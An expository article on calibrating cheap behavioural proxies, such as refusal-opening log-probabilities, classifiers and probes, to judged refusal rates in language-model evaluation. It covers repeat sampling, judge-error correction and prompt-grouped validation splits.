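# Calibrating behavioural proxies to judged rates in language-model evaluation: prompt-grouped validation, isotonic maps and hierarchical binomial models

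## Judged rates, proxies and repeated prompts

In language-model evaluation, a behavioural proxy is a quickly computed score that stands in for a slower judgement of what a model did. Researchers who study refusal, for example, can have a person read every answer and mark the ones that decline the request. They can also compute, in a fraction of a second, the probability that the model opens its answer with "I can't", and take a high value as a sign of refusal. Calibration is needed to turn that probability into an estimate of how often the model refuses. An evaluator collects judgements on a sample of responses, fits a function from score to observed frequency, and checks the function on prompts not used in the fitting. No single publication appears to set out the whole procedure. Its parts come from work on calibrating automatic judges, the statistics of repeated measurements, and studies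 of data leakage, where information from the test data slips into training.

The *judge* is the person or language model that decides whether a response shows the behaviour. The *judged rate* is the share of a model's responses, to one prompt or a set of prompts, that the judge marks as showing it. A *proxy* is any score that is easier to obtain than the judge's verdict and that an evaluator uses in its place to predict it. The same system can fill either role, so a small refusal classifier is a proxy when the target is a human verdict but a judge when an even simpler score has to predict the classifier's output.

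### Why evaluators want a rate

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can draw a refusal on Monday and a helpful answer on Tuesday. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, therefore define the quantity of interest for a prompt $x^{(m)}$ as a probability:

$$\theta_m = P\big(b(y) = 1 \mid x^{(m)}\big)$$

Here $y$ is a randomly generated response and $b(y)$ is the judge's verdict, 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in the response and 0 if not. The average of $\theta_m$ over all prompts is the model's rate on the whole set. If the judge is erratic, $\theta_m$ describes the model and judge together.

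How reliable a single verdict is depends on the prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words). Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one kind of verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single response matched the verdict over many samples 92.5% of the time. Instability varied widely by topic. Larsen called a prompt unstable when fewer than 16 of its 20 responses agreed, and found that 89.3% of the requests about copyrighted text were unstable but none of the requests about self-harm were, although Larsen sorted the prompts into topics by keyword.

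Rare behaviours are also hard to compare across models. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives refusal rates on benign requests of 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, two older Anthropic models. At 0.05%, an evaluator expects one refusal in 2,000 responses, so telling the two models apart takes thousands of verdicts on each.

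Judging a response costs more than generating it. In the experiments in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), the trusted judge cost 16 times as much as the cheap one. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) covered 32 models and 631 prompts, about 20,000 queries, and rejected GPT-4o as judge because of the price. A single pass can still be inexpensive. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) put GPT-4o at about $10 per 1,000 refusal classifications, so 20,000 verdicts would cost about $200. The cost rises with repetition. Sampling ten responses per prompt would raise the 20,000 verdicts to 200,000, and every new model or revised rubric requires another round of verdicts. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), with 100 responses in each of 48 experimental cells, needed 4,800 more verdicts for each additional judge.

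### Kinds of proxy

The proxies that take the least compute don't require the model to generate a response. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so before the model writes anything, an evaluator can estimate the probability that its response will open with a refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) adds up the probabilities of the tokens that most often begin a given model's refusals and converts the total $P$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. For Google's small Gemma 2B IT model, the sum needed only one token.

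Other versions score whole phrases. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sums the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases, each computed as the product of its token probabilities. Each extra token lowers a phrase's probability, so short phrases dominate the total. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each phrase's log-probability by its length in tokens and keeping the highest result. This makes languages easier to compare, but the score is no longer the probability of any event, so it does not directly give a refusal rate.

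A small trained classifier labels the finished response. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for refusals, trained several language models on about 2,600 human judgements and compared them by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. A trained version of GPT-3.5-turbo reached 0.84 and took about 112 seconds per evaluation pass, while the much smaller BERT reached 0.75 in about 4 seconds. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* used a SORRY-Bench classifier in place of GPT-4o and tested both against human labels on 200 responses. The classifier matched the human labels 90.0% of the time, and GPT-4o matched them 94.0% of the time. The four-point loss looks modest given that two human annotators agreed on only 90.5%. A classifier can also save a lot of money. *Cannot or Should Not?* estimated that its own cost half a cent per 1,000 classifications.

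A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, with weights chosen to best predict some label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fits probes to the activations of the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B at the last token of the prompt. One of several targets is whether the answer will be a refusal or simply wrong. The paper also fits baselines that use only features of the prompt. This comparison matters because a probe can score well by detecting the type of question, without picking up anything about the model's own behaviour. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models seldom give.

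### One refusal-opening proxy, checked against verdicts

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used the log-probability of "I can't" to trace how training examples shape refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The score is the logarithm of the summed probabilities of two spellings, one for each form of the apostrophe. To check the score, they generated full completions for 11,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and labelled them with a language model and human review. Human and model labels agreed closely on a sample of 100 (kappa 0.934). Llama refused 3,516 of the prompts (32.0%), including 62.7% of the harmful ones and 1.2% of the harmless ones.

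About 88% of these refusals began with "I can't", so matching on that opening misses the rest. The score had an AUROC of 0.764 on a balanced validation sample.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen refusal has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-refusal, with ties counting half. The curve plots the share of refusals above each possible cut-off on the score against the share of non-refusals above it. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1. An AUROC of 0.764 means that the refusal has the higher score in about 76 of every 100 pairs of a refusal and a non-refusal.

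The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten or taking its exponential doesn't change the AUROC, so it carries no information about the predicted rate. Habibi and colleagues, for example, fitted a regression that predicts the log-probability from the model's activations, then looked for the cut-off that best separated refusals from compliance. On one set of harmful prompts, the cut-off was −27.95. Taken literally, that is a probability below one in a trillion, yet their rule classes everything above it as a refusal.

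The average probability is harder to interpret. Across 2,500 harmful prompts, the mean probability of "I can't" was 63.1%, close to the model's 62.7% refusal rate on harmful prompts in the full data set. The refusal rate was 74.0% on another sample of 100 harmful prompts, where a different judge read continuations of at most 30 tokens. The prompts, judge and response length differ between these figures, so neither comparison tests calibration. Even if the averages matched exactly, the match could come from errors that cancel out.

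### Discrimination and calibration

*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks responses that show the behaviour above those that do not, regardless of the score's scale. *Calibration*, as a property, is agreement between predicted and judged rates. The invented example below has ten responses, two of them refusals, and two scores that an evaluator might read as probabilities.

| Response | Verdict | Score A | Score B |
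|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refused | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | not refused | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 3 | refused | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 4 to 10 | not refused | 0.10 each | 0.50 each |
| Mean | 0.20 refused | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Both scores rank the responses in the same order. Each orders 15 of the 16 pairs of a refusal and a non-refusal correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. But A implies the correct refusal rate of 0.20, while B implies 0.60.

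The Brier score registers the difference. It is the mean squared error between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the verdict $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Score A gets 0.088 and B gets 0.25. Predicting 0.20 for every response would get 0.16, so B does worse than a constant even though its ranking is excellent. The constant has the right average but no discrimination. Because the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, evaluators usually need to look at each separately as well. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the ordinary calibration check, which sorts predictions into bins and compares the mean prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. Ten responses are far too few for this check, and A may be right on average but wrong at particular values.

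An evaluator can repair a proxy's scale with an increasing function, but not its ranking. Mapping 0.90 to 0.60, 0.85 to 0.40, 0.75 to 0.30 and 0.50 to 0.10 turns B into A, but no increasing function can lift response 3 above response 2. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *proxymate*, a framework for testing proxies at Meta. They write that recalibration can correct the scale, while poor discrimination calls for a different or retrained proxy.

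Confidence intervals computed from uncalibrated proxy scores can miss the judged value. Landesberg and Narayan scored responses to 4,961 prompts with a cheap language model and computed 95% confidence intervals from the raw scores. In 50 repetitions, none of the intervals contained the value that the expensive judge gave.

### The running example

All calculations from here on use one invented data set. It has 200 harmless prompts and six models from three families. A *model family* is a set of models from one developer that share a base model or training recipe. Each model answers each prompt ten times, and a judge marks each of the 12,000 responses as "refused" or "not refused". The mean refusal rate is 0.20. The proxy is the log-probability of a refusal opening.

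| Prompt | Model | Repeat | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 1 | −1.2 | refused |
| 1 | A1 | 2 | −1.2 | not refused |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 1 | A2 | 1 | −3.5 | not refused |
| 2 | A1 | 1 | −9.4 | not refused |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 200 | C2 | 10 | −7.8 | not refused |

Each combination of prompt and model has only one score, because the score depends on nothing after the end of the prompt. The 12,000 verdicts therefore have only 1,200 scores between them. Rows that share a prompt are not independent, so splitting them between the training and test data leaks information from the training data into the test.

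An evaluator might want the rate for a single prompt. Suppose the judge marks six of A1's ten responses to prompt 1 as refusals. The judged rate is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.15, while the score of −1.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.30. Part of this gap could come from refusals that begin with other words.

More often the question concerns one model over many prompts, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from generating different answers to a fixed question from the noise in which questions were drawn. More repeats per prompt reduce the first kind, which is enough if only the 200 prompts tested are of interest. If those prompts stand for harmless requests in general, the second kind remains however many repeats are run. The evaluator must also say whether the rate counts responses or prompts. In an illustration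 from *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), 45% of responses show the target behaviour but 90% of prompts have at least one response that does.

A proxy can be too noisy to predict single cases but still be useful for estimating averages. Darmon and colleagues report a model that predicted customers' non-payment 60 days ahead. Its individual predictions failed the precision tests, but across 27 experimental comparisons its estimated effects tracked the true ones with a slope of 0.98 and an $R^2$ of 0.82 (Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality). The team still trusted the model only for the direction of an effect.

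The rate is hardest to estimate for a model that no judge has yet assessed, say D1 from a fourth family. The evaluator has D1's scores but no verdicts, so has to assume that a given score means the same in D1 as in the six earlier models. Differences between families can make that assumption false.

The evaluator first collects judged responses and splits them by prompt, holding out all responses to some prompts. The next step is to fit either an isotonic map or a hierarchical binomial model to the remaining responses and test it on the held-out prompts. An isotonic map allows any relationship in which the predicted rate never falls as the proxy score rises, while a hierarchical binomial model gives prompts and models their own effects. Before applying the fit to another model family, the evaluator judges a small sample of that family's responses and refits if the predictions don't match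 the judged rates.

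## Collecting judged responses: prompts, repeats and judge error

An evaluator limited to 2,000 verdicts on one model can give it 200 prompts ten times each, as in the invented example, or 2,000 prompts once each. Using more prompts gives a much more precise estimate of how often the model refuses harmless requests in general, because responses to the same prompt tend to receive the same verdict.

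### The variance of a mean rate

Let $\mu$ be the average of the per-prompt refusal rates $\theta_m$ over all the prompts the evaluator might have drawn. The variance of a verdict has a between-prompt part $\sigma_b^2$, which is the variance of the $\theta_m$, and a within-prompt part $\sigma_w^2 = E[\theta_m(1-\theta_m)]$. For a yes-or-no verdict the two variances add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$. The *intraclass correlation* is the share that comes from differences between prompts:

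$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0, all prompts have the same refusal rate, so a repeat is as informative as a new prompt. If $\rho$ is 1, the model always refuses some prompts and never refuses the others, so a second response to a prompt adds no information.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the variance of the mean rate for $N$ prompts with $R$ responses each:

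$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NR}$$

Repeats reduce only the second term. Suppose model A1 in the invented example has a mean refusal rate of 0.20 and an intraclass correlation of 0.5. The total variance is $0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.16$, so each component is 0.08.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.00080 | 0.028 |
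| 200 | 10 | 0.00044 | 0.021 |
| 200 | unlimited | 0.00040 | 0.020 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.00008 | 0.009 |

Collecting ten responses per prompt rather than one requires 1,800 more verdicts and lowers the standard error from 0.028 to 0.021. Using those 1,800 verdicts on new prompts instead lowers it from 0.028 to 0.009.

The *design effect* is the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance, compared with the same number of independent verdicts:

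$$1 + (R-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$$

The 2,000 responses to 200 prompts therefore carry about as much information as $2{,}000 / 5.5 \approx 364$ independent responses. Treating all 2,000 as independent gives a standard error of 0.009 instead of the correct 0.021.

If the evaluator cares only about these 200 prompts, the same shortcut overstates the standard error. The between-prompt term drops out, and the correct standard error is $\sqrt{0.08/2{,}000} \approx 0.006$. Zhou and colleagues measured both errors on 99 programming problems, which they gave to 16 models five times each. Intervals that pooled all the runs were typically half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the 99 problems. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

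The intraclass correlations in that study ran from 0.59 to 0.95, but they come from code generation at a low temperature. Sampling at a higher temperature raises the within-prompt variance. In Larsen's study of refusals, the verdict changed across random seeds for 5% to 12% of harmful prompts at temperature 0 and for 12% to 24% at temperature 1. The value of 0.5 used here is an assumption, which an evaluator would replace with an estimate from a pilot. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that even at $\rho = 0.1$, ten responses per prompt have a design effect of 1.9.

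Prompts can also be clustered. Ten variants of each of 20 requests provide much less information than 200 unrelated prompts. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew 100 arithmetic problems from a benchmark built on templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. Pilot data on other questions predicted the increase closely, so an evaluator can estimate how much near-duplicates will increase the standard deviation before collecting verdicts.

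### When to repeat a prompt

If new prompts are free and only verdicts cost money, the best number of responses per prompt, $R$, is one. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this by fixing the total $T = NR$. The variance is then $(R\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)/T$, which rises with $R$.

Good prompts usually do cost something, since a person has to write them and check that they really are harmless. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ and each judged response costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues put the best number of repeats at

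$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} \cdot \frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

In the example the two variances are equal, so a prompt that costs as much as 25 judged responses justifies five repeats. The supply of prompts can also run out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) covers this case with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score. It recommends using all the available questions first, then varying the wording of the instructions, and only then repeating questions under the same wording.

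Some quantities, such as the rate for a single prompt, can't be estimated without repeats. One response gives almost no information about that rate, and even ten responses without a refusal are compatible with a refusal rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

An evaluator who wants to find the worst prompts for a rare behaviour also needs repeats. If a prompt produces the behaviour once in 1,000 responses, a sample of ten responses will miss it 99% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They used the ten highest values in a small evaluation set to forecast the highest value among many more queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. To save compute, they mostly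 calculated the probability of one specific harmful output, which is itself a proxy for the probability of the behaviour.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 responses to each of several hundred harmful queries. Many queries that looked safe after one response eventually produced a harmful one. But one response to each of many prompts gives the best estimate of the average rate across prompts, even for a rare behaviour.

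Repeats are also needed to fit the prompt effects in a hierarchical binomial model. If A1 answers every prompt once and refuses 20% of them, each prompt may have a refusal rate of 0.20, or A1 may always refuse a fifth of the prompts and never refuse the rest. The data look the same in both cases. With two or more responses per prompt, the evaluator can separate the variances. If $\hat p_m$ is the share of refusals among the $R$ responses to prompt $m$, and $s^2(\hat p)$ is the variance of those shares across prompts, Zhou and colleagues use

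$$\hat\sigma_w^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \frac{R}{R-1}\,\hat p_m(1-\hat p_m), \qquad \hat\sigma_b^2 = s^2(\hat p) - \frac{\hat\sigma_w^2}{R}$$

Two or three runs proved enough for a pilot. Having six models answer the same prompt also provides some repetition, which is enough to estimate what the models have in common on that prompt. Estimating how one model's own rate varies from prompt to prompt requires repeats from that model.

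An evaluator can repeat only some of the prompts. With 2,000 verdicts, they could judge one response to each of 1,600 prompts and a second response to a random 400 of those prompts. In the invented example, this raises the standard error only from 0.0089 to 0.0097, and the evaluator can estimate the intraclass correlation from the 400 pairs. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a similar plan in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, using 1,100 runs on 880 coding tasks. They ran every task once and a random 220 a second time, then used the number of disagreements to set the width of the confidence interval. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower on average than those from choosing the 1,100 runs at random, by a median of 30.6%. These intervals apply only to the 880 tasks and the planned runs, so they don't include uncertainty about new tasks.

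The red-teaming study gives a reason to report the counts in full. It discusses a model card in which four of 328 prompts were flagged after five responses to each, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts flagged. The rate per response matters too, because users receive responses, but readers can't calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of flagged responses among the 1,640.

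### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator can keep sampling until the estimate is precise enough, instead of fixing the number of repeats. The UK AI Security Institute's optstop software does this by recalculating a credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) as verdicts come in. It stops sampling a prompt when that prompt's interval is narrower than a chosen width, and stops the whole run when the interval for the model's average rate is narrow enough. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, because a run of zeros can make a rare behaviour look absent.

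Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested optstop on nine evaluations with about 200 items and ten repeats each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and between 59% and 84% where responses were scored as right or wrong. The average score changed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The savings look large because they are measured against ten repeats per prompt, which is a wasteful baseline. In the invented example, a fixed plan of two responses per prompt also saves 80% of the verdicts and raises the standard error only from 0.021 to 0.024. The intervals can also be too narrow. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time contained it about 80% of the time. The items must also come in random order, because otherwise stopping early may produce an estimate based on the easy ones.

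### Correcting for judge error

If the evaluator only wants to predict what the judge would say, the judge's verdict is correct by definition. But a language-model judge often stands in for careful human reading, and then its mistakes bias the rate. The judge's *sensitivity* is the probability that it marks a true refusal as "refused". Its *specificity* is the probability that it marks a true non-refusal as "not refused". *Youden's J* combines them:

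$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1. A judge that marks refusals and non-refusals as "refused" equally often has a $J$ of 0. If the true refusal rate is $\pi$, the judge will on average report

$$p = \pi \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})$$

If the true refusal rate is 0.20 and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the judge correctly labels 0.18 of all responses as refusals and wrongly labels another 0.08, a tenth of the remaining 0.80. The judged rate is therefore $0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26$. False alarms outnumber misses because there are four times as many non-refusals as refusals. With these error rates, the judge overstates true rates below 0.5 and understates those above it. A model that never refuses would have a judged refusal rate of 10%.

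Solving the equation for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\hat p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.26 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.20$$

The correction needs estimates of sensitivity and specificity from responses that a person has also labelled, and the errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a variance that includes them. For $n$ judged responses, with human labels on $m_1$ true refusals and $m_0$ true non-refusals, it is

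$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2\,\text{spec}\,(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \frac{\pi^2\,\text{sens}\,(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}\right]$$

With 2,000 prompts judged once, 100 human-labelled refusals and 100 human-labelled non-refusals, the standard error is 0.033. Most of it comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, because most responses are not refusals. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend an unequal split, which here assigns about 148 of the 200 labels to non-refusals and reduces the standard error to 0.029. The formula assumes that the labels are independent, so the human-labelled responses should come from different prompts.

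A person could also label 200 randomly chosen responses without any language-model judge. The standard error would then be 0.028, slightly better than with the judge. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, a judge with 0.90 sensitivity and specificity beats human labels alone only for true rates between about 0.17 and 0.83. For rare refusals, an evaluator who already has human labels may do better to use them directly. (Prediction-powered estimation combines the two kinds of verdict in another way.)

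The Rogan-Gladen correction has the advantage of staying valid when the new responses contain more or fewer refusals than the human-labelled ones, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. These may differ from one evaluated model to another.

### Asking the same judge again

Repeated verdicts on one response do little to correct a judge's mistakes. A judge that mistakes a cautious answer for a refusal will probably do so again, and a majority vote over ten verdicts will then give the same wrong label.

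Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven small and medium-sized models on whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged each answer ten times under each of three prompts. On the balanced part of the data, the correlation $\rho$ between verdicts on the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, even among answers with the same true label. By the design-effect formula, ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The formula also limits the equivalent number to $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.8 no number of repeats is equivalent to more than 1.25 independent verdicts.

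The model they propose for such data is a *beta-binomial latent class model*. "Latent class" means that the true label is unobserved. Each response has its own probability of being marked "refused", drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1). The mean of that distribution is the sensitivity for true refusals and one minus the specificity for non-refusals. Given its own probability, a response's verdicts are independent. The number $k$ of "refused" verdicts out of $n$ then follows

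$$k \sim \pi\,\text{BetaBin}\big(n,\ \text{sens}\cdot s,\ (1-\text{sens})s\big) + (1-\pi)\,\text{BetaBin}\big(n,\ (1-\text{spec})s,\ \text{spec}\cdot s\big)$$

with $s = (1-\rho)/\rho$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between verdicts on one response. When $\rho$ is close to 1, each response's probability is close to 0 or 1. Some non-refusals then get ten "refused" verdicts out of ten and look exactly like true refusals.

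A simpler binomial model ignores the correlation between verdicts on the same item, and so treats consistent verdicts as if they were accurate. It underestimated the judges' total error in all 42 of Zhang and Martinez's settings. Majority voting fails for the same reason. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.30, sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.85, a single verdict per item overstated the rate by about 0.08. Taking the majority of ten verdicts removed this bias when the verdicts were independent, but at a correlation of 0.9 the bias was still 0.08.

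The beta-binomial model can estimate sensitivity and specificity without any human labels, given at least five verdicts per response and a $J$ above zero, but its estimates are poor when $J$ is small. In three settings with $J$ near 0.16, the estimated rate was off by 0.286 on average, and labelling 5% of the items cut the error to 0.030. This somewhat overstates the benefit of labelling, because the labelled items were chosen to contain the right mix of true labels. Still, a few human labels are a better use of money than more verdicts from the same judge.

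Adding different judges helps less than adding independent ones would, because judges share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the design effect to a panel of nine judges from seven model families. The judges' errors have an average correlation of 0.44, which makes their nine votes equivalent to about two independent votes.

### Contested responses

Judges can also disagree because they apply different definitions. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) had seven automatic judges label about 563,000 responses as harmful or safe. Fleiss' kappa, the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, was 0.23. Two judges that used similar methods agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa 0.67), while StrongReject, which looks mainly at whether the model complied, hardly agreed with a judge based on Claude (0.03).

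To get cleaner labels for training classifiers, Jeon and colleagues dropped every response that one to four judges had called harmful, about 45% of the data. Kappa rose to 0.81 even though the judges were no more reliable, because removing disagreements raises measured agreement whatever the quality of the judges.

The filter also changes any rate estimated afterwards. The table shows the same filter applied to votes for "refused" in two invented sets of 1,000 responses, with seven judges per response.

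| Votes for "refused" | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 500 |
| 1 to 3 | 430 | 300 |
| 4 | 20 | 150 |
| 5 to 7 | 180 | 50 |
| Refusal rate by majority vote, all responses | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Refusal rate after filtering | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The filter removes 450 responses from each set. In set 1, most of them are non-refusals that one to three judges misread, so the refusal rate rises. In set 2, many are refusals that only a bare majority of judges labelled as refusals, so the rate falls. If the sets came from two models, filtering would create a large difference between models that refuse equally often.

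Accuracy figures from filtered data are inflated too. In the filtered part of Jeon and colleagues' test set, all seven judges had a precision of 1.000, meaning that every response they called harmful was harmful. Jeon and colleagues note that this follows from how the subset was built. One of the trained classifiers also had an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.80 on the filtered part, against 0.55 on the full test set. They take this as a sign that noisy labels had been lowering the score. But the filter removes difficult responses as well as badly labelled ones, and either could explain the improvement.

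Filtering out contested responses also distorts a calibrator fitted to the remaining data. Contested responses are likely to have middling proxy scores and refusal rates. Without them, the fitted curve rises too steeply and predicts rates that are too extreme for new, unfiltered responses. An evaluator who wants a rate should keep the contested responses, label them by majority vote or by a person's decision, and store the individual votes.

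## Splitting the data by prompt

The evaluator divides the verdicts into training data, for fitting the calibrator, and test data, for checking it. A *row split* assigns each judged response to one side at random. In the invented example each model answers each prompt ten times, so a row split leaves nearly every prompt on both sides. The test then measures how well the calibrator predicts new responses to prompts already in the training data, but the evaluator usually wants to know how well it predicts responses to new prompts. A *prompt-grouped split* puts every response to a prompt, from every model, on the same side.

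Evaluators often repeat the split by *cross-validation*. They divide the data into, say, five parts called *folds*, fit on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until each fold has been the test set once. They must again choose whether to build the folds from random responses or whole prompts.

### How a shared prompt leaks

Suppose a row split puts 80% of model A1's 2,000 verdicts in the training data. Each prompt then has about eight training responses and two test responses from A1. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, A1 refuses some prompts far more often than others. If it refused a prompt in seven of the eight training responses, it will probably refuse in the two test responses as well. A fitted model that can identify the prompt can use those training verdicts to predict the test verdicts well, even if it has learned nothing about how the proxy score relates to refusal. It can't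 do this for a new prompt, which has no training verdicts.

Responses from other models also leak information about the test data. If A2 often refuses a prompt, A1 probably refuses it more often than it refuses most prompts, so training on A2's responses to that prompt partly reveals A1's test results. A prompt-grouped split therefore keeps all six models' responses to a prompt together.

The limiting case is a predictor that ignores the score and only remembers each prompt's average training verdict. Under a row split, a test verdict varies around its prompt's own rate with the within-prompt variance of 0.08, and the remembered average of eight verdicts misses that rate with variance 0.08/8. The expected squared error is therefore

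$$0.08 + \frac{0.08}{8} = 0.09$$

Predicting 0.20 for every response gives an error of 0.16, so under the row split this predictor appears to remove 44% of the error. On new prompts, it can do no better than predict the overall mean, which gives an error of 0.16. If it instead predicts the average of an unrelated old prompt, the error is $0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25$.

The leak also occurs with two responses per prompt instead of ten. For 80% of the test responses, the other response to the same prompt is still in the training data. A predictor that moves that other response's verdict halfway towards the overall mean has an error of 0.12 on these test responses.

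### Why flexible models leak more

How much a row split understates the error depends on how finely the fitted model distinguishes prompts. Suppose the score carries no information and the model predicts the average training verdict of $m$ prompts that it cannot distinguish. Under a row split, the test prompt is one of the $m$, so its own training verdicts pull the prediction towards its rate. A new prompt contributes nothing to the average. The covariance between prediction and verdict is therefore $\sigma_b^2/m$ under a row split and zero for a new prompt, where $\sigma_b^2 = 0.08$ is the between-prompt variance. This makes the squared error $2\sigma_b^2/m$ lower under the row split.

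| Prompts averaged in each prediction ($m$) | Squared error, row split | Squared error, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.153 | 0.169 |
| 40 | 0.158 | 0.162 |
| 200 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

An isotonic map takes one score per response and predicts a single rate for each stretch of neighbouring scores. A1's ten responses to a prompt share one score, so the eight in the training data help set the rate predicted for the two in the test data. This effect is small where a stretch covers dozens of prompts, but at the ends of the range a stretch may cover only one. If A1 refused its highest-scoring prompt in all eight training responses, the map predicts a rate of 1.0 there, and the two test responses will usually be refusals too, which makes the prediction look accurate.

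A text classifier or a linear probe gets far more information about the prompt. A response normally repeats words from its prompt, so a classifier can recognise the topic. A probe that reads the activations at the last token of the prompt gets the same input for all ten repeats. With a few thousand activations and only 200 prompts, a linear probe can generally fit any pattern of refusals across the prompts, including a random one.

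### Gaps between the two splits

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, compared the two kinds of split for detectors that predict whether a language model has answered a question correctly. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the main comparison used 1,077 questions about 335 scientists from their main data set, ScientistQA, all on facts that the model had shown it knew. Even with only about three questions per person, a small neural network that read the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.904 when they split the questions at random, but 0.765 when they kept all questions about a person on the same side of the split.

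Their own detector's score hardly changed, from 0.917 under the random split to 0.908 under the grouped one. This detector measures how the model's preference between two answers shifts as words are removed from the question, and passes 127 features to a logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights. The two detectors score almost the same under the random split but differ by 0.143 under the grouped split. An evaluator who picks a proxy by its score on a random split can therefore choose one that does much worse on new prompts.

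The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The grouped figures come from five-fold cross-validation and the random ones from single held-out sets, so the protocols differ in more than the splitting unit. The paper's text also gives 0.730 for the neural network, but its table gives 0.765. The table lists gaps of similar size for Mistral and Qwen models, but Tong and colleagues write that they did not complete the check on those models. The two detectors also use different features, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of flexibility.

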